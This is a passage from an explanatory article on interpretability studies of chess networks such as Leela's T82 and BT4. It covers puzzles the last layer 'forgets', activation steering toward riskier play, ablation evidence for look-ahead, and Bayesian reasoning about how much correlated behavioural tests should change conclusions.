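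| Solved with a search of 8 positions | 53.7% | 99.98% |
| Solved with a search of 128 positions | 92.0% | >99.99% |

The last layer usually improves the move. It sharply raises the solution's probability on solved puzzles but lowers it on forgotten ones. Sandmann and colleagues think T82 learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but overrides the right move when the position requires a sacrifice. Using a different method, Lin and colleagues traced BT4's failure to find a mate in one to a similar problem, an excessive emphasis on defense.

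### Pushing the network toward riskier play

Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by changing T82's activations. They used the hand-written scores of an old version of Stockfish to measure how much a move reduces the opponent's threats. They then used 10,000 ordinary positions to calculate which change to the activations would make T82 favor threat-reducing moves more, and applied the opposite change just before the last layer.

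The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that the team hadn't used to choose the setting. On the 10,000-puzzle ChessBench set, accuracy rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The altered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed, but failed 129 that the original had solved. Random changes to the activations helped much less, so the direction of the change mattered.

The 71.7% result supports the explanation, but less directly than it appears to. The change also solved 34.4% of the ChessBench puzzles that no layer had solved before, and in those it could not have been restoring an earlier solution. Aggressive moves are unusually likely to be right in puzzles, so a general push toward aggression would solve some of them whatever the middle layers had computed. The team checked whether the effect came only from favoring checks, captures and sacrifices. Those preferences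 explained part of it, but changing the weight on the opponent's threats helped more than the preferences predicted.

It is also uncertain how many of the forgotten solutions came from look-ahead. The early layers favor captures, and most of the solutions are captures. In one mate in two, the correct queen sacrifice was already the top choice after the first of the 15 layers, at 63%. The sacrifice probably ranked first because it takes a piece, not because that layer had calculated the mate.

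The team therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for this test, disrupting the square of a later move had a larger effect than nearly all disruptions of random squares. A stricter test used the puzzles where this held and where the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the connection that carries information back from the player's second move removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when the strongest other connection in the same head was cut.

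When the team also cut a similar connection in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the control. These are minimum estimates, because the information may travel by other routes. T82 may have solved many of the other forgotten puzzles partway through by simpler means. But in a considerable number, information about a later move supported the right choice until nearly the end and the network still played something else, so a wrong answer doesn't show that look-ahead is absent.

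### What the evaluations add

The team gave T82 two positions from each forgotten puzzle, one after the solution's first move and one after the move T82 had chosen. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head gave the first position a higher chance of winning. In the puzzle position itself, before either move, it gave an average win probability of only 21.6%. So the value head usually rated the better position higher once the move was on the board, but its estimate beforehand didn't reflect the win.

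An outside experimenter could make the same comparison, since it uses only the network's outputs, but it wouldn't show that a middle layer had found the move. A network with no look-ahead could miss a sacrifice and then recognize the winning position that follows it.

The two puzzle averages are also relevant to the dispute over p.b.'s composed problems. Leela's evaluations were about 40% on the solved mates and 30% on the unsolved ones, compared with 63.0% and 21.6% on these Lichess puzzles. We would expect this wider gap if the composed problems were too hard for Leela to work out, as one of the look-ahead paper's authors replied. The comparison is imperfect because the forgotten puzzles are a special selection of the failures and nearly all of them start with a forcing move.

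Sandmann and colleagues offer another reason why a correct move can come with a low evaluation. In theory, the value of a position under a given policy equals the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each move:

*V*(position) = Σ π(*m*) × *V*(position after *m*)

For the forgotten puzzles, the right side gives an average win probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's own output of 21.6%. The evaluation may therefore be low partly because the policy would probably play another move. For the same reason, a network that ranks the winning move first with a probability of only 35% might rate the position well below a certain win.

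This doesn't fully answer p.b. Leela's value head was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and when the team ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it favored the solution in 99.4% of them. A value head with access to the winning line should therefore have predicted a good result. The middle layers' computation apparently didn't establish that the position was won.

### How to read a failure

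The forgotten puzzles weaken the earlier inference that a network wasn't following the line in a single pass if it fails a simple position but solves it with a small search attached. A search of 128 positions solves 92.0% of these puzzles, yet T82 often had information about the line and didn't act on it.

The experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing positions where the winning first move is quiet. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a check, a capture or a sacrifice. A preference for safe play should do much less harm when the first move is quiet, so failures on these positions are better evidence of limited look-ahead. Quiet moves often leave the opponent more replies, so the experimenter would need to match the two groups for the number of lines as well as for length.

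Reporting the kind of mistake also helps. A network that plays a quiet move instead of a sound sacrifice may have calculated the sacrifice but still selected the safer move. A preference for safer moves can't explain an unsound sacrifice that loses a piece to a simple reply. In the minimal pair described earlier, a wrong knight sacrifice in position B is therefore stronger evidence against look-ahead than a missed one in position A.

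### What the tests can exclude

Behavior can rule out some explanations because they make definite predictions. The comparisons with the retrieval program and the simple rule already rule out copying the nearest training position and following a one-move rule, at least for Razlighi and colleagues' models.

Behavior can also show that a network does not choose its moves through reliable deep search. BT4 fails to complete about 42% of mates in five, and T82 misses many mates in two among the forgotten puzzles. A network that searched reliably to those depths and acted on the results would not make these mistakes. However, these failures do not rule out calculations that the network performs but does not use when choosing a move.

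For most of the other questions, tests can only make one answer more likely than another. These questions include whether the network looks further ahead on rare motifs than on common ones, whether it considers replies outside the main line, and whether its skill carries over to a new goal. In each case, another explanation of the results remains possible, such as an unlucky choice of positions or a pattern that happens to be general enough.

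Behavioral tests can't distinguish compiled look-ahead from sufficiently rich multi-move patterns. In compiled look-ahead, training has turned the steps of following a line into a fixed procedure that runs in a single pass. For a rook mate, the procedure might find the squares from which the rook could give check, then test whether the king can escape and whether a piece can block the check or capture the rook. A multi-move pattern learned from examples might consist of exactly those conditions. If both cover the same positions, they give the same move every time.

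Looking inside the network might help if the two methods have different intermediate steps. A network that follows the line should represent the board after the pawn captures on g6, with the h-file open, before it represents the mate. A network that checks the conditions directly doesn't have to represent that board. If the intermediate steps are also the same, the remaining disagreement is only about terminology.

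Behavior can still show how general the network's procedure is. The more kinds of combination the procedure handles, the less it matters whether we call it calculation or pattern recognition, because the network can then do much of what people care about when they ask whether it looks ahead.

### How much should one result change our minds?

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh results that make an explanation more likely without proving it. For two competing explanations,

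odds after the result = odds before × P(result | look-ahead) / P(result | recognition)

A good test score is weak evidence of look-ahead if a network that recognizes patterns would probably get one too. All the probabilities in the following examples are invented. Suppose look-ahead and pattern recognition are equally likely at first, and a network then scores well on ordinary mates in two. The probability of that score is 0.9 if the network looks ahead and 0.8 if it recognizes patterns. The ratio is 1.125, so the probability of look-ahead rises only from 50% to 53%.

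Now suppose the network passes a set of minimal pairs in which the refutation comes several plies later. If the probability of passing is 0.7 with look-ahead and 0.2 with recognition, the ratio is 3.5, and the probability of look-ahead rises from 50% to 78%. This test is more informative even though a network that looks ahead is less likely to pass it.

The same numbers determine how much a failure should count. If a network that looks ahead has a 0.3 probability of failing the minimal pairs, and one that recognizes patterns has a 0.8 probability, a failure lowers the probability of look-ahead from 50% to 27%. After learning about forgotten puzzles, we might realize that a last layer that favors cautious moves could make a network fail despite looking ahead. If we therefore reduce the chance of passing with look-ahead from 0.7 to 0.5, a failure lowers the probability of look-ahead only to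 38%.

In real experiments, researchers have to estimate these probabilities, and two researchers may reasonably choose different values. Writing the estimates down before running the test is still useful, because if the two probabilities are nearly equal, the result will hardly change anyone's mind.

### Why a battery of tests adds less than it seems

One test with a ratio of 3.5 raises the probability to 78%. If several such tests were independent, their ratios would multiply. Passing two would give a combined ratio of 3.5² = 12.25 and a probability of 92%. Passing five would give 3.5⁵, or about 525, and a probability of 99.8%.

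This multiplication is valid only if, under each explanation, passing one test does not make passing the next more likely. Chess tests rarely meet this condition. Researchers often take positions from Lichess, use Stockfish to decide the answers and run every test on the same network. If that network's training covered the exceptions in one set of minimal pairs, it probably covered those in the next set too.

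Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network without look-ahead has a 10% chance of having learned all the exceptions, in which case it passes every test. Otherwise, it has a one-in-nine chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing one test is then 10% + 90% × 1/9 = 20%, as before, but its chance of passing two is about 11% instead of 4%. If a network with look-ahead has a 70% chance of passing each test, also independently, two passes raise the probability of look-ahead to 82% instead of 92%.

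More tests of the same kind can't remove this doubt, because a network without look-ahead has at least a 10% chance of passing them all, however many the experimenter runs. Starting from even odds, the probability that the network looks ahead can't rise above 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%, even if a network with look-ahead were certain to pass every test.

A weakness that affects several tests can also exaggerate a network's failures. A network with a strong preference for safe play might do badly on long mates, composed problems and minimal pairs because all three contain many sacrifices. Counting these as three separate failures would count the same cause three times.

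Adding a test with different weaknesses is therefore better than repeating a similar one. Excluding a class of positions from training reduces the risk that the network has learned the exceptions, but the excluded positions may still call for sacrifices. Mates that begin with a quiet move avoid much of the problem with safe play, though the training data may contain many similar mates. Briefly retraining the network on a new goal, such as King of the Hill, makes its stored mating patterns less useful, but the retraining may be inadequate. If a network passed all three tests, its success would be hard to explain by any one of these problems, while a mixed result would suggest which problem to investigate next.
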